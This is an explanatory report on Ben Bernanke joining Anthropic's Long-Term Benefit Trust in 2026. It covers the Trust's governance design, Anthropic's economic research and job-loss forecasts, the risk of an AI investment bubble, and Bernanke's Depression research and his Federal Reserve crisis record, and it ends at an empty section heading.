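# Ben Bernanke's appointment to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

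## What is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and why was it created?

Ben Bernanke, the economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2026. The Trust is a small group of outsiders with the right to elect a majority of the company's board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and take none of its profits. When it announced his appointment, Anthropic described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

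Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. It reported revenue of $17.0 billion to investors for the third quarter of 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq that November.

### How shareholders control an ordinary company

The shareholders of an ordinary American company elect its board of directors. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, and the chief executive hires the managers who run the business. Shareholders decide very little about what the company makes or how, and their influence comes from electing the board.

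When Anthropic explained the Trust to the public in 2023, it began with what ties directors to shareholders. Shareholders can elect and remove directors and sue those who fail in their legal duties. Many companies also pay directors partly in shares, so directors gain when the share price rises. Customers, neighbours and the general public have no comparable rights. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the directors of an ordinary company may favour these groups at the shareholders' expense. Anthropic took no side, but argued that, whatever the law allows, all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors towards the shareholders' financial interest.

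### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public purpose in its charter, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares. The charter commits Anthropic to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company adopted this wording shortly after its founding. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who looked up the old charters, found that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

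Being a public benefit corporation can affect how a company's directors may respond to a takeover bid. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, his offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to own the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

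Public benefit corporation status does not change how directors are elected, however. Shareholders still choose them, and a director who gives up profit for the mission can lose the seat at the next vote. People outside the company gain no vote and no right to sue. Anthropic itself said in 2023 that the law gave its directors latitude to consider the public but did not make them answerable to the public or give them a reason to use that latitude. Directors also have considerable freedom to judge whether they have balanced profit and public benefit well, since public benefit is much harder to measure. There is also little experience to draw on. Ortutay noted that the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

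### The problem the founders wanted to solve

Anthropic's case for going further rests on the economic concept of an externality, a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on someone who took no part in it. A factory's pollution is the usual example. Anthropic also mentioned the risk that banks create for the whole financial system, a risk Bernanke studied for much of his academic career.

The argument is that customers, workers and suppliers make contracts with a company, so they can bargain for terms that reflect what they give up. Members of the public who have no dealings with the company cannot charge it for harm or pay it for a benefit it might not otherwise provide. The larger these effects on outsiders become, the less reason there is to expect a board that answers only to shareholders to serve everyone else.

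Anthropic thought that AI's effects on society might be larger than those of any earlier technology. The risks it listed included national security threats, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity", but it also expected enormous gains in health and safety. Laws and social norms partly restrain other dangerous industries. Anthropic believed they had not caught up with AI, so it had to rely more on its own rules.

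Anthropic held that profit and public benefit mostly support each other, because research on the safety of the most advanced models requires building such models, and sales help pay for that. It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and focus on rare ones where the stakes are extreme. One of its examples was whether the company's leaders have good reason to test a future model carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying to reach the market first.

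This is the company's own account of its motives, and the reasoning has a gap. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) identified three beliefs that a company must hold before it gives outsiders power over its investors. It must believe that it should run partly for the good of society, that directors appointed by investors cannot be relied on to do so, and that people who answer only to themselves can represent society instead. The argument from externalities supports the first two beliefs but does little to support the third, because even if shareholders represent the public poorly, it doesn't follow that five trustees would represent it well.

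Fried and Reiter also had doubts because no pay scheme can tie a trustee to benefiting society. A company can reward directors for producing profit because profit can be counted, but benefit to society is open-ended. Most critics of such arrangements conclude that the outsiders will do too little and give way to investors, founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter thought that the outsiders might also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission.

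### How the Trust is built

Legally, the Trust is a purpose trust. In most trusts, trustees look after property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of beneficiaries, which a Delaware statute permits. The Trust's aim matches Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers so that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

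Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the Trust arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They named no enforcer from the general public, so the people the Trust is meant to benefit depend on others to hold the trustees to their duties.

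When Anthropic closed a large funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to give the Trust a vote in the company. The amendment created Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock lets the Trust elect and remove a certain number of directors and entitles it to advance notice of some major corporate actions. It now carries no claim on profits, though in 2023 Morley and colleagues described its financial claim as very small. The trustees cannot sell the stock, and they vote it as a unit. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the company merged the original thousand shares into one in September 2026.

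American corporate law leaves the election of directors to shareholders. Anthropic worked within that rule by making the Trust what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with a vote but no money at stake. Directors elected by the Trust therefore have to consider a voter that gains nothing from a higher share price.

For the same reason, the trustees hold no equity or other financial interest in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time and service. They would therefore lose no money by choosing directors who were willing to delay a profitable model, whereas a director with a large shareholding might lose a fortune by voting for the delay.

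### From one seat to a majority

The Trust received its power in stages. Anthropic wrote the Trust's forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used that time to look for weaknesses in the design and search for suitable people.

Under the 2023 design, Anthropic's board had five seats. The Trust would elect one director at first, then two, then a majority of three. Each increase would happen on a set date or when the company had raised a certain amount of money, and the Trust would in any case elect a majority within four years. The design also created one new board seat for investors in the 2023 and later funding rounds.

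Anthropic said it was going slowly to give itself time to correct mistakes in an untried structure. It also suspected that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as the company's effects on the world grow.

The board now has seven seats, and the Trust has the right to elect four of them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates that right to February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that the trustees had used it to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority for the first time, well before September 2027, the date by which the business ethicist Kingston understood Anthropic to have promised one.

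The Trust lost its majority of sitting directors when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May. By early October the trustees had not replaced him, as loops pointed out. So when Bernanke joined in July, the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tied vote. The vacancy, which the trustees were responsible for filling, therefore reduced the influence that the Trust's rights were supposed to give it.

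After Anthropic's stock market listing in November, the board kept its split of four seats for the Trust and three for shareholders. The Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth, whose appointment or removal also needs the consent of a board committee. Ortutay reported that the founders would probably control that committee. Shareholders elect the remaining three directors, and the seven co-founders hold a narrow majority in that vote. Because of the Trust's power over the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some of the usual governance requirements, as Reuters journalists explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

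### Trustees are not directors

Bernanke is one of up to five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He did not join Anthropic's board, and trustees and directors do different work.

The seven directors oversee the company. They can question and replace the chief executive, and they vote on the largest decisions. The trustees choose most of the directors and advise both the board and the company's leaders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) highlights Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or setting strategy. If Anthropic were deciding whether to release a risky model, Narasimhan, as a director, could take part in the board's oversight of that decision. Bernanke could offer his opinion, but his formal power would be to vote, alongside the other trustees, on whether directors like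 Narasimhan should keep their seats.

The directors whom the Trust elects owe duties to the company and its shareholders, like the rest of the board, so they are not the Trust's delegates. Anthropic said they answer to the Trust "as well as to stockholders". Gadinis thought this limited what the trustees could achieve. He told Ortutay that if trustees dislike what the board is doing, they have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and they may be unable to remove a majority.

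### An experiment with few precedents

Anthropic called the Long-Term Benefit Trust "an experiment" in 2023 and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to anyone else. Morley and colleagues, who had drafted the documents, called it "a kind of modest experiment". Because the designers doubted that they had got everything right at the first attempt, they included ways to change the Trust. One of these lets a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent.

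Anthropic had few precedents to copy. Fried and Reiter looked for other companies that take money from profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule them, and found only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Foundations and similar bodies control a number of other well-known businesses, but some of these, such as Bosch and Patagonia, have no outside investors to overrule. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but the missions of the bodies that control them fit well with making money.

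Neither precedent is encouraging. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power over the ice cream maker's social mission. The two sides settled their differences in private for about twenty years, until a dispute over sales in Israel in 2021 led to lawsuits and boycotts. Sales there continued against the board's wishes. The directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he soon returned and all but one of the original directors left.

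Two cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and Fried and Reiter did not say that every such arrangement must fail. Unlike in either case, Anthropic's shareholders have a way to take away the trustees' power. Fried and Reiter thought this made a damaging clash with investors less likely, but also made the trustees more likely to do too little.

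## What was announced in July 2026, and why did the Trust choose Bernanke?

On 9 July 2026, Anthropic announced that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke as a member. The decision formally belonged to the existing trustees, who select new ones in consultation with the company. Singh, writing for Reuters, and the business news site Quartz both attributed the appointment to the company instead. Quartz also wrote that the Trust picks its members independently of Anthropic's management, which leaves out the consultation.

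Anthropic introduced Bernanke as a Distinguished Fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and summarised his years at the Federal Reserve and his Nobel-winning research on banks and the Great Depression. It also restated that trustees receive no equity or share of profits and are paid only for "time and service".

Bernanke's statement was short and general, and did not mention jobs, wages or financial markets. He said AI's potential was "enormous", as was "the range of outcomes", and that the outcome would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". He called Anthropic's governance structure unique and described it as an attempt to make sure AI's long-run benefits far outweigh its risks. He promised to contribute in any way he could.

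Anthropic wrote that Bernanke would "lend his insight to our economic research" and to other areas of the company's work. Quartz reported that economic analysis would be his "primary contribution", but Anthropic had not ranked his tasks. The research role is in addition to a trustee's ordinary work of choosing directors and advising the company.

The appointment came about a month after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing and about six weeks after a funding round valued the company at $965 billion. The same day, according to PYMNTS's *Former Fed Chief Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Watchdog Group*, Anthropic opened a website where users can ask about AI's effects on jobs, society and families.

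### Reasons from the Trust, the company and the press

Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said the trustees chose Bernanke because he had led the country through the financial crisis with "expertise, independence, and sound judgment". Shah said this was the standard the Trust looked for as AI's impact grew. Like Bernanke, Shah stressed institutions, which he thought would matter as much as the technology.

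Shah had been more specific about the expertise he wanted when he commented on earlier appointments. When Richard Fontaine joined, Anthropic quoted Shah on Fontaine's national security experience. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, it quoted Shah as saying the Trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing competition between countries. In his remarks about Bernanke, Shah did not say that the Trust needed an economist. A former judge or military commander with a record of independence could have met the same standard. However, praise on the day of an appointment is weak evidence of how the trustees compared candidates, and Shah may have thought the case for an economist was too obvious to make.

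Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, said AI might have larger economic effects than any other technology in modern history, and that Anthropic had a "dual responsibility to understand those effects and to act on them". She expected Bernanke's judgment to help the company better anticipate and respond to AI's effects on workers and economies around the world.

Her reason explains why Anthropic would want Bernanke's advice, but not why he needed a seat on the Trust to give it. The company already had outside economists on its Economic Advisory Council, which it set up in 2025 and whose members include Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, as UVA Darden (2025) announced. The council advises on the economic implications of AI and supports Anthropic's research on the subject, according to *Anthropic Forms Economic Advisory Council to Guide AI Impact Research*. Charles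 Jones, a Stanford economist, took leave from his university to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the company. He also co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR, his institute at Stanford. Bernanke could have joined the council and given the same economic advice without any power over Anthropic's directors. Shah's emphasis on independence and judgment better explains why he was given that power.

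Press reports added two narrower subjects, the loss of white-collar jobs and the danger of an investment bubble. *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic监督机构 将关注AI就业与金融风险* (2026), a short item from the Shanghai news outlet Yicai (第一财经), credited the Financial Times and reported that Bernanke said he was particularly concerned about white-collar employment, the labour market and the financial risks of the AI investment boom. *伯南克加入Anthropic，负责监督信托机构*, from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), instead listed white-collar jobs and bubble fears among the matters he would advise on.

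Both versions cover the same subjects, but they differ on whether these are Bernanke's personal concerns or part of his task. Anthropic's announcement supports the part about employment, since Daniela Amodei spoke about workforces. It doesn't mention a bubble, so the press reports are the only source for that part.

### The economic research he is to advise on

Anthropic's economics team studies how AI affects individuals, firms and whole economies. The team publishes its own research and pays for work by outsiders, according to Anthropic's *Economics*. Its main product is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and public data on how people use Claude. The data cover every US state and hundreds of occupations. They also distinguish what Anthropic calls augmenting, where a person collaborates with Claude on a task, from automating, where the person hands the task over.

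The Index uses a sample of real conversations, which Anthropic analyses with methods meant to protect users' privacy. Anthropic (2026) explained in January that the sample includes both the Claude app, which consumers use, and the interface that mostly businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Researchers match the task in each conversation to the occupation that usually performs it. For example, a request for help with a marketing plan counts towards marketing managers, whatever the user's actual job.

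In January 2026, Anthropic added five basic measures, which it obtains by having Claude answer the same questions about every sampled conversation. They cover the complexity of the task, the skill it requires, its purpose (work, education or personal), how much Claude decided on its own, and whether Claude succeeded. This lets Anthropic classify a very large number of conversations, but Claude is judging its own success.

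The report for June 2026 has an example of how quickly people are handing work over. In the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool for programmers, the typical session that produced a blog post contained one human instruction. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output.

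The same report contains evidence that people stay involved in the most valuable work. In chat and Cowork, conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about the tasks of the worst-paid, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic argued that if people remain involved in the highest-value tasks, AI looks more like a help to workers than a replacement. That inference depends on people's habits, though, and the blog post example suggests that those habits change with the product they use.

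Anthropic began a survey in April 2026 because usage data cannot show what people expect to happen to their jobs. It linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of their sessions. Nearly six in ten thought AI would be able to do a larger share of their work in a year than it could already, and more than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People early in their careers worried most about losing their jobs, and those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

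Roughly 30% of the respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and managers were also heavily over-represented. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied, so someone who lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude would be unlikely to appear in the results.

### Dario Amodei's forecast

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made some of the best-known predictions about AI and employment. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that within one to five years AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. Amodei also urged companies and policymakers to stop "sugarcoating" the danger.

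The prediction was about entry-level jobs, but *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a longer Wallstreetcn article by 杨 on Bernanke's appointment, described it as covering up to half of white-collar jobs in general. That would be a far larger loss, because it would include experienced lawyers, managers and accountants as well as new graduates.

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since. In an essay of January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. By May he sounded more hopeful, and Lichtenberg (2026) described him as changing the narrative in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Amodei suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the remaining 10%, which would expand to fill their time and make them about ten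 times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce.

In June he returned to the more pessimistic view. He said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and that governments might need to respond with wage insurance or a universal basic income. That was his most recent position when Bernanke joined the Trust a few weeks later.

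### What the employment data showed

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was much less alarmed. In an essay published about two weeks after Bernanke's appointment, McCrory drew on 18 months of the company's research and found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June. It had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

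He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. But Lichtenberg pointed out that McCrory had also noticed weaker hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, the group Amodei was most worried about.

The weaker hiring fitted earlier research from Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A relative decline also grows when employment rises faster elsewhere, so the figure doesn't mean that AI had destroyed 13% of those jobs. It is still a large difference for people starting their careers.

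AI may affect pay before it affects employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the asset manager Apollo used Anthropic's Index to divide 321 occupations into those with high and low use of AI. They then compared how wages and employment changed in each group between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the high-use occupations declined 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok suggested that employers were keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

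The study's method assumes that pay in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Anything else that slowed pay in the exposed occupations after 2023 would look like an effect of AI. The study also covers workers of all ages, so it cannot test a forecast about entry-level jobs. Service workers had the largest decline, at 24.3%, and top earners had no significant decline, which doesn't fit the usual picture of threatened office professionals.

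Two later studies by Anthropic's economists suggest how employment could fall among the young without many layoffs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. By August, AI agents that worked interactively with staff were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Checking their output had become a bottleneck, and hiring managers put less weight on technical knowledge and more on judgment and autonomy, which new graduates have had little chance to show.

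In November, the same team at Anthropic published *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neither study covers a representative group of employers, because Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies and the 58 companies were its customers. Still, both are consistent with the Stanford result and with what McCrory noticed in July.

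Amodei's forecast has not come true, but its five years do not end until May 2030. The unemployment rate may also miss early signs of disruption, since a graduate who cannot find an office job may take a worse one or go back to university, and would not count as unemployed. McCrory accepted that change could become much more abrupt if AI began to automate innovation. An economist advising Anthropic would therefore have a disagreement to work on between a chief executive who expects severe disruption and a research team that had found little of it by July.

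### The investment bubble

The other subject in the press reports is the money flowing into AI. In December 2025, *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) had already linked the company's plans for a listing to fears about the markets. If investors have overestimated future profits from AI, share prices could fall sharply and lead households to cut their spending.

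Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, roughly estimated the damage if the ratio of share prices to company earnings fell by a quarter, from 40 to 30. American households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose roughly $10 trillion if the whole adjustment came through lower prices. By the standard estimate, people spend about two cents less for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose, so spending would fall by about $200 billion.

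Relative to the size of the economy, the loss of wealth would be about half what Americans lost when house prices and then shares fell after 2006. Housing made up half of that earlier loss, and a fall in housing wealth reduces spending at least twice as much as an equal fall in the value of shares. Bivens therefore found the prospect less frightening than 2008. But his calculation covers only household spending. A crash can also damage banks and other lenders, and much of Bernanke's research was about that damage.

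It is less clear how Anthropic could use advice about a bubble. The Trust has no influence over what other companies spend on data centres or what investors pay for their shares. Bernanke could advise Anthropic to be cautious about its own borrowing and long-term commitments. He could also ask whether it would keep paying for safety research if funding suddenly dried up. He would be advising a company that benefits from the boom and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

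### What Anthropic did not announce

Anthropic did not say how long Bernanke would serve or how much it would pay him for his "time and service." For a trustee with no shares, the fee is the main financial tie to the company, so its size has some bearing on his independence.

Anthropic also did not say who first suggested Bernanke, whether the trustees considered anyone else, or what the company told them when they consulted it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees set out to find an economist or wanted Bernanke in particular. Anthropic did not mention the Trust's remaining vacancy in the announcement, although 杨 reported that the company intended to add another trustee.

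Anthropic listed only one current position for Bernanke, his fellowship at Brookings, but he has also advised financial firms. In April 2015 he became an adviser to Citadel, a large hedge fund (Fortune, 2015). That same month he became a senior adviser to the bond investor Pimco, and by December he also sat on its Global Advisory Board (Fortune, 2015). Anthropic did not say whether he still held any of these positions in July 2026. These roles matter because Anthropic describes its trustees as independent of its investors, and a firm that Bernanke advised could buy Anthropic's shares or lend it money.

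## What does Bernanke's record offer the Trust?

Bernanke taught economics for 23 years, first at Stanford and then at Princeton, before he joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2002. He left in 2005 to chair President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and returned in February 2006 to run the Fed for eight years, according to the Brookings Institution's *Ben S. Bernanke*. His best-known research was about financial crises, a subject he had studied since the early 1980s by the time he had to respond to one in 2008.

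### How bank failures deepened the Great Depression

More than 9,000 American banks failed between 1929 and 1933, according to Law & Liberty's *Causes of the Great Depression*, a review of Bernanke's essays on the period. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz gave the leading account of why this mattered, arguing in 1963 that the failures shrank the money supply. In *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* (1983), Bernanke agreed that money was important but doubted that it could explain why the Depression was so deep and lasted so long.

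Bernanke's own explanation starts with the difficulty of telling a borrower with a sound project from one who will waste the money. Banks get better at this by screening applicants, monitoring loans and dealing with the same customers for years. He called the total expense of getting savings to good borrowers, including the losses caused by bad ones, the "cost of credit intermediation".

When a bank fails, much of its knowledge about its customers is lost, and another lender has to build it up again. The surviving banks move money out of loans and into assets they can sell quickly, in case their own depositors panic. Large companies can issue bonds or use their cash, but households, farmers and small firms depend on banks, so they pay more for credit or go without. They then spend less, and the slump gets worse.

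Borrowers also became riskier. Prices and incomes fell while debts stayed fixed in dollars, so debt payments rose from 9% of national income in 1929 to 19.8% in 1932–33. Borrowers had less collateral, and banks turned away people they would have lent to in better times.

The timing of the fall in lending supports this account. By October 1930, industrial production had dropped 25%, but bank credit had barely declined. The long contraction in credit began with the first wave of bank failures in November. In October 1931, the worst month for failures before the government closed all the banks in March 1933, the net reduction in bank loans equalled 31% of that month's personal income.

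Bernanke also tested the idea on monthly data from 1919 to 1941. Equations that used only unexpected changes in money or prices captured at most half of the fall in output between mid-1930 and March 1933. When he added the deposits of failed banks and the debts of failed businesses, the equations' mean squared error fell by about half.

He acknowledged a problem with this test. If depositors ran on banks because they expected production to fall, bank failures would come before the slump without causing it. He answered that some panics began with events that had little to do with American production, such as a scandal at a New York bank and the collapse of Austria's Kreditanstalt. But he accepted that this might not convince a "determined skeptic". His theory was also not meant to explain how the Depression began in 1929.

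In a later survey of research on many countries, Bernanke treated monetary shocks as a major driving force of the Depression, and financial crisis as one of the ways those shocks hurt the economy. The Money Illusion's *Ben Bernanke*, a post on an economics blog, went further and took the 1983 paper as evidence that falling total spending, rather than the banking crises, caused the Depression. It cited his remark that most large companies had enough cash to finance any expansion they wanted. That is a fair point about large companies, but Bernanke argued that smaller borrowers spent less because they could not get credit.

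In 2022 Bernanke shared the Nobel prize in economics equally with Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, "for research on banks and financial crises". Diamond and Dybvig had shown in theory why banks are vulnerable to runs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* highlighted the finding that avoiding bank collapses is vital. The prize did not cover Bernanke's years at the Fed, although the Nobel organisation's popular summary, *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises*, credits the laureates' insights with helping the world to manage later crises better.

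In his 1983 paper, Bernanke noted that before Congress created the Fed in 1913, associations of city banks called clearinghouses usually contained panics by suspending withdrawals. Friedman and Schwartz argued that the clearinghouses then left the job to the Fed, which proved unable or unwilling to do it. Anthropic's Trust could similarly make directors or regulators less careful if they assumed the trustees would catch serious mistakes.

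### The financial accelerator

Bernanke developed the part of his argument about borrowers' collateral with the economist Mark Gertler in 1989, and Simon Gilchrist later joined them. They called the result the financial accelerator. It explains how a modest shock to the economy can turn into a large one.

The theory depends on the external finance premium, which is the extra cost of borrowing money compared with using one's own. Lenders charge a higher premium when the borrower has less of its own wealth at stake. In the model that the three published in 1999, the relationship is:

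expected return on capital ÷ safe interest rate = s(assets ÷ net worth)

Both returns are gross, so a 5% return counts as 1.05. Net worth is what a firm owns minus what it owes, and the function s rises as the firm relies more on debt.

Suppose a firm owns machines worth $100 million and owes $60 million, so its net worth is $40 million. The safe interest rate is 3% and lenders charge the firm 2 percentage points more, so it borrows at 5%. It plans an expansion that would earn 5.5%, so the loan is worth taking.

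The price of machines then falls by 10%. The firm's machines are now worth $90 million, but it still owes $60 million, so its net worth drops by a quarter, to $30 million. The ratio of its assets to its net worth rises from 2.5 to 3. If lenders respond by raising the premium to 3 points, the loan costs 6% and the firm cancels the expansion, even though the project would still earn 5.5%.

If many firms do the same, demand for machines drops and the price falls again. Another 5% drop leaves this firm with machines worth $85.5 million and a net worth of $25.5 million. Machine prices have fallen by 14.5% in total, but the firm has lost 36% of its net worth, and lenders have reason to raise the premium again. In a boom, the same process runs in reverse and encourages firms to borrow too much.

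In the 1999 model, the accelerator made the initial response of output to a change in monetary policy about 50% larger. That figure depends on the values the economists chose for the model, but the mechanism applies wherever companies borrow against assets whose prices can fall, such as data centres and AI chips.

Bernanke's research also bears on a danger that Anthropic's products might create. The Next Web's *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (2026) called his specialism "uncomfortably on point", because regulators were watching Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for threats to the banking system. Bernanke can judge how far the damage might spread if an attack made depositors lose confidence in a bank. He would need others to tell him how likely Mythos was to enable such an attack.

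### What the Fed did in the crisis

The Fed's main aim in the crisis of 2007–09 was to stop lending from drying up or becoming far more costly, according to Economics Observatory's *Banking crises*. Bernanke had described this danger in 1983. The Fed lent to financial firms and foreign central banks, cut interest rates almost to zero, and then bought bonds on a very large scale to push down long-term rates.

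| Date | Action | Size |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Loan to support JPMorgan Chase's purchase of the investment bank Bear Stearns | About $29 billion |
| September 2008 | Emergency loan to the insurer AIG | $85 billion at first |
| September 2007 to December 2008 | Cuts in the target for short-term interest rates | From 5.25% to between 0 and 0.25% |
| December 2008 | Dollar loans to foreign central banks, at their peak | About $580 billion |
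| January 2009 | Holdings of short-term business debt, near their peak | About $350 billion |
| November 2008 to March 2010 | First round of bond purchases | About $1.7 trillion |
| November 2010 to June 2011 | Second round of bond purchases | $600 billion |
| September 2011 to December 2012 | Exchange of short-term for long-term government bonds | $667 billion |
| From September 2012 | Third round of bond purchases | $40 billion a month, then $85 billion from January 2013 |

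The Fed's total assets grew from less than $0.9 trillion before the crisis to about $4.1 trillion when Bernanke left. Unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009 and had fallen to 6.6% by January 2014. The Fed cannot take all the credit, since Congress also gave the Treasury $700 billion to support the financial system and passed a large package of spending and tax cuts.

In 2009 the Fed and other regulators also ran stress tests, which estimated how much each of the 19 largest American banks would lose in a severe recession. They published the results for each bank and told ten to raise a combined $75 billion. Bernanke later described the tests as a turning point, because investors could now tell which banks were sound. Running these tests was probably the closest he came in the crisis to overseeing an AI company, where outsiders also depend on tests they cannot run themselves. But the regulators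 had the legal power to demand data from the banks and make them raise money.

### The case against his record

In March 2007 Bernanke told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) "seems likely to be contained". Within 18 months the financial system was close to collapse.

He later admitted the mistake. In September 2010 he told Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that losses on subprime loans were too small to explain the crisis by themselves. The greater damage, he said, came when investors panicked and stopped making the short-term loans that financial firms relied on. This explanation is reasonable, but it is an awkward defence for an authority on bank runs, who failed to see this one coming partly because it began outside ordinary banks.

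The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008 is the most disputed episode. Bernanke has maintained that the Fed had no legal way to save Lehman because the bank had found no buyer and lacked the collateral for a large enough loan. The commission found instead that officials had let Lehman fail for several reasons, including a mistaken belief that the markets were prepared for it, and had cited the lack of legal authority only afterwards. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2018 book that Lehman did have enough collateral.

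Bernanke added to the confusion himself. In his 2015 memoir, *The Courage to Act*, he wrote that in the days after Lehman failed, he and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, had been deliberately vague about whether they could have prevented the failure, because they feared that admitting they were powerless would make the panic worse. He later wondered whether they should have been more open. The Fed also left interest rates unchanged the day after Lehman failed, which he came to regard as a mistake.

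The commission's report, published in January 2011, concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. The six members chosen by Democrats endorsed it, and the four chosen by Republicans dissented. The report blamed the Fed for failing to use its power under a 1994 law to set sensible standards for mortgage lending. Much of the worst lending took place under Bernanke's predecessor, Alan Greenspan. But Bernanke sat on the Fed's board for most of that time, and the Fed did not adopt strict rules until July 2008. He told the commission that the failure to regulate mortgage lending was the Fed's most severe in the crisis.

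Critics also said that the rescues protected reckless firms from their own mistakes. AIG's trading partners, for example, were repaid in full. Bernanke answered that AIG's collapse would have hurt far more people than those at fault. The government eventually recovered its money with a profit. When the Fed began its second round of bond purchases, a group of economists and investors warned in an open letter that the purchases risked inflation and a debased currency. Inflation stayed mostly below the Fed's 2% goal for the rest of Bernanke's term. The complaint that the purchases enriched people who already owned shares is harder to dismiss, although Bernanke argued that the effect on inequality was small and that workers benefited from the added jobs.

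Bernanke's record only partly supports the "sound judgment" that Shah praised. Bernanke was slow to see the danger and then acted quickly and on a very large scale. Early recognition would be more useful to Anthropic's trustees, since they have no emergency powers once a crisis has started.

### Independence at the Fed and on the Trust

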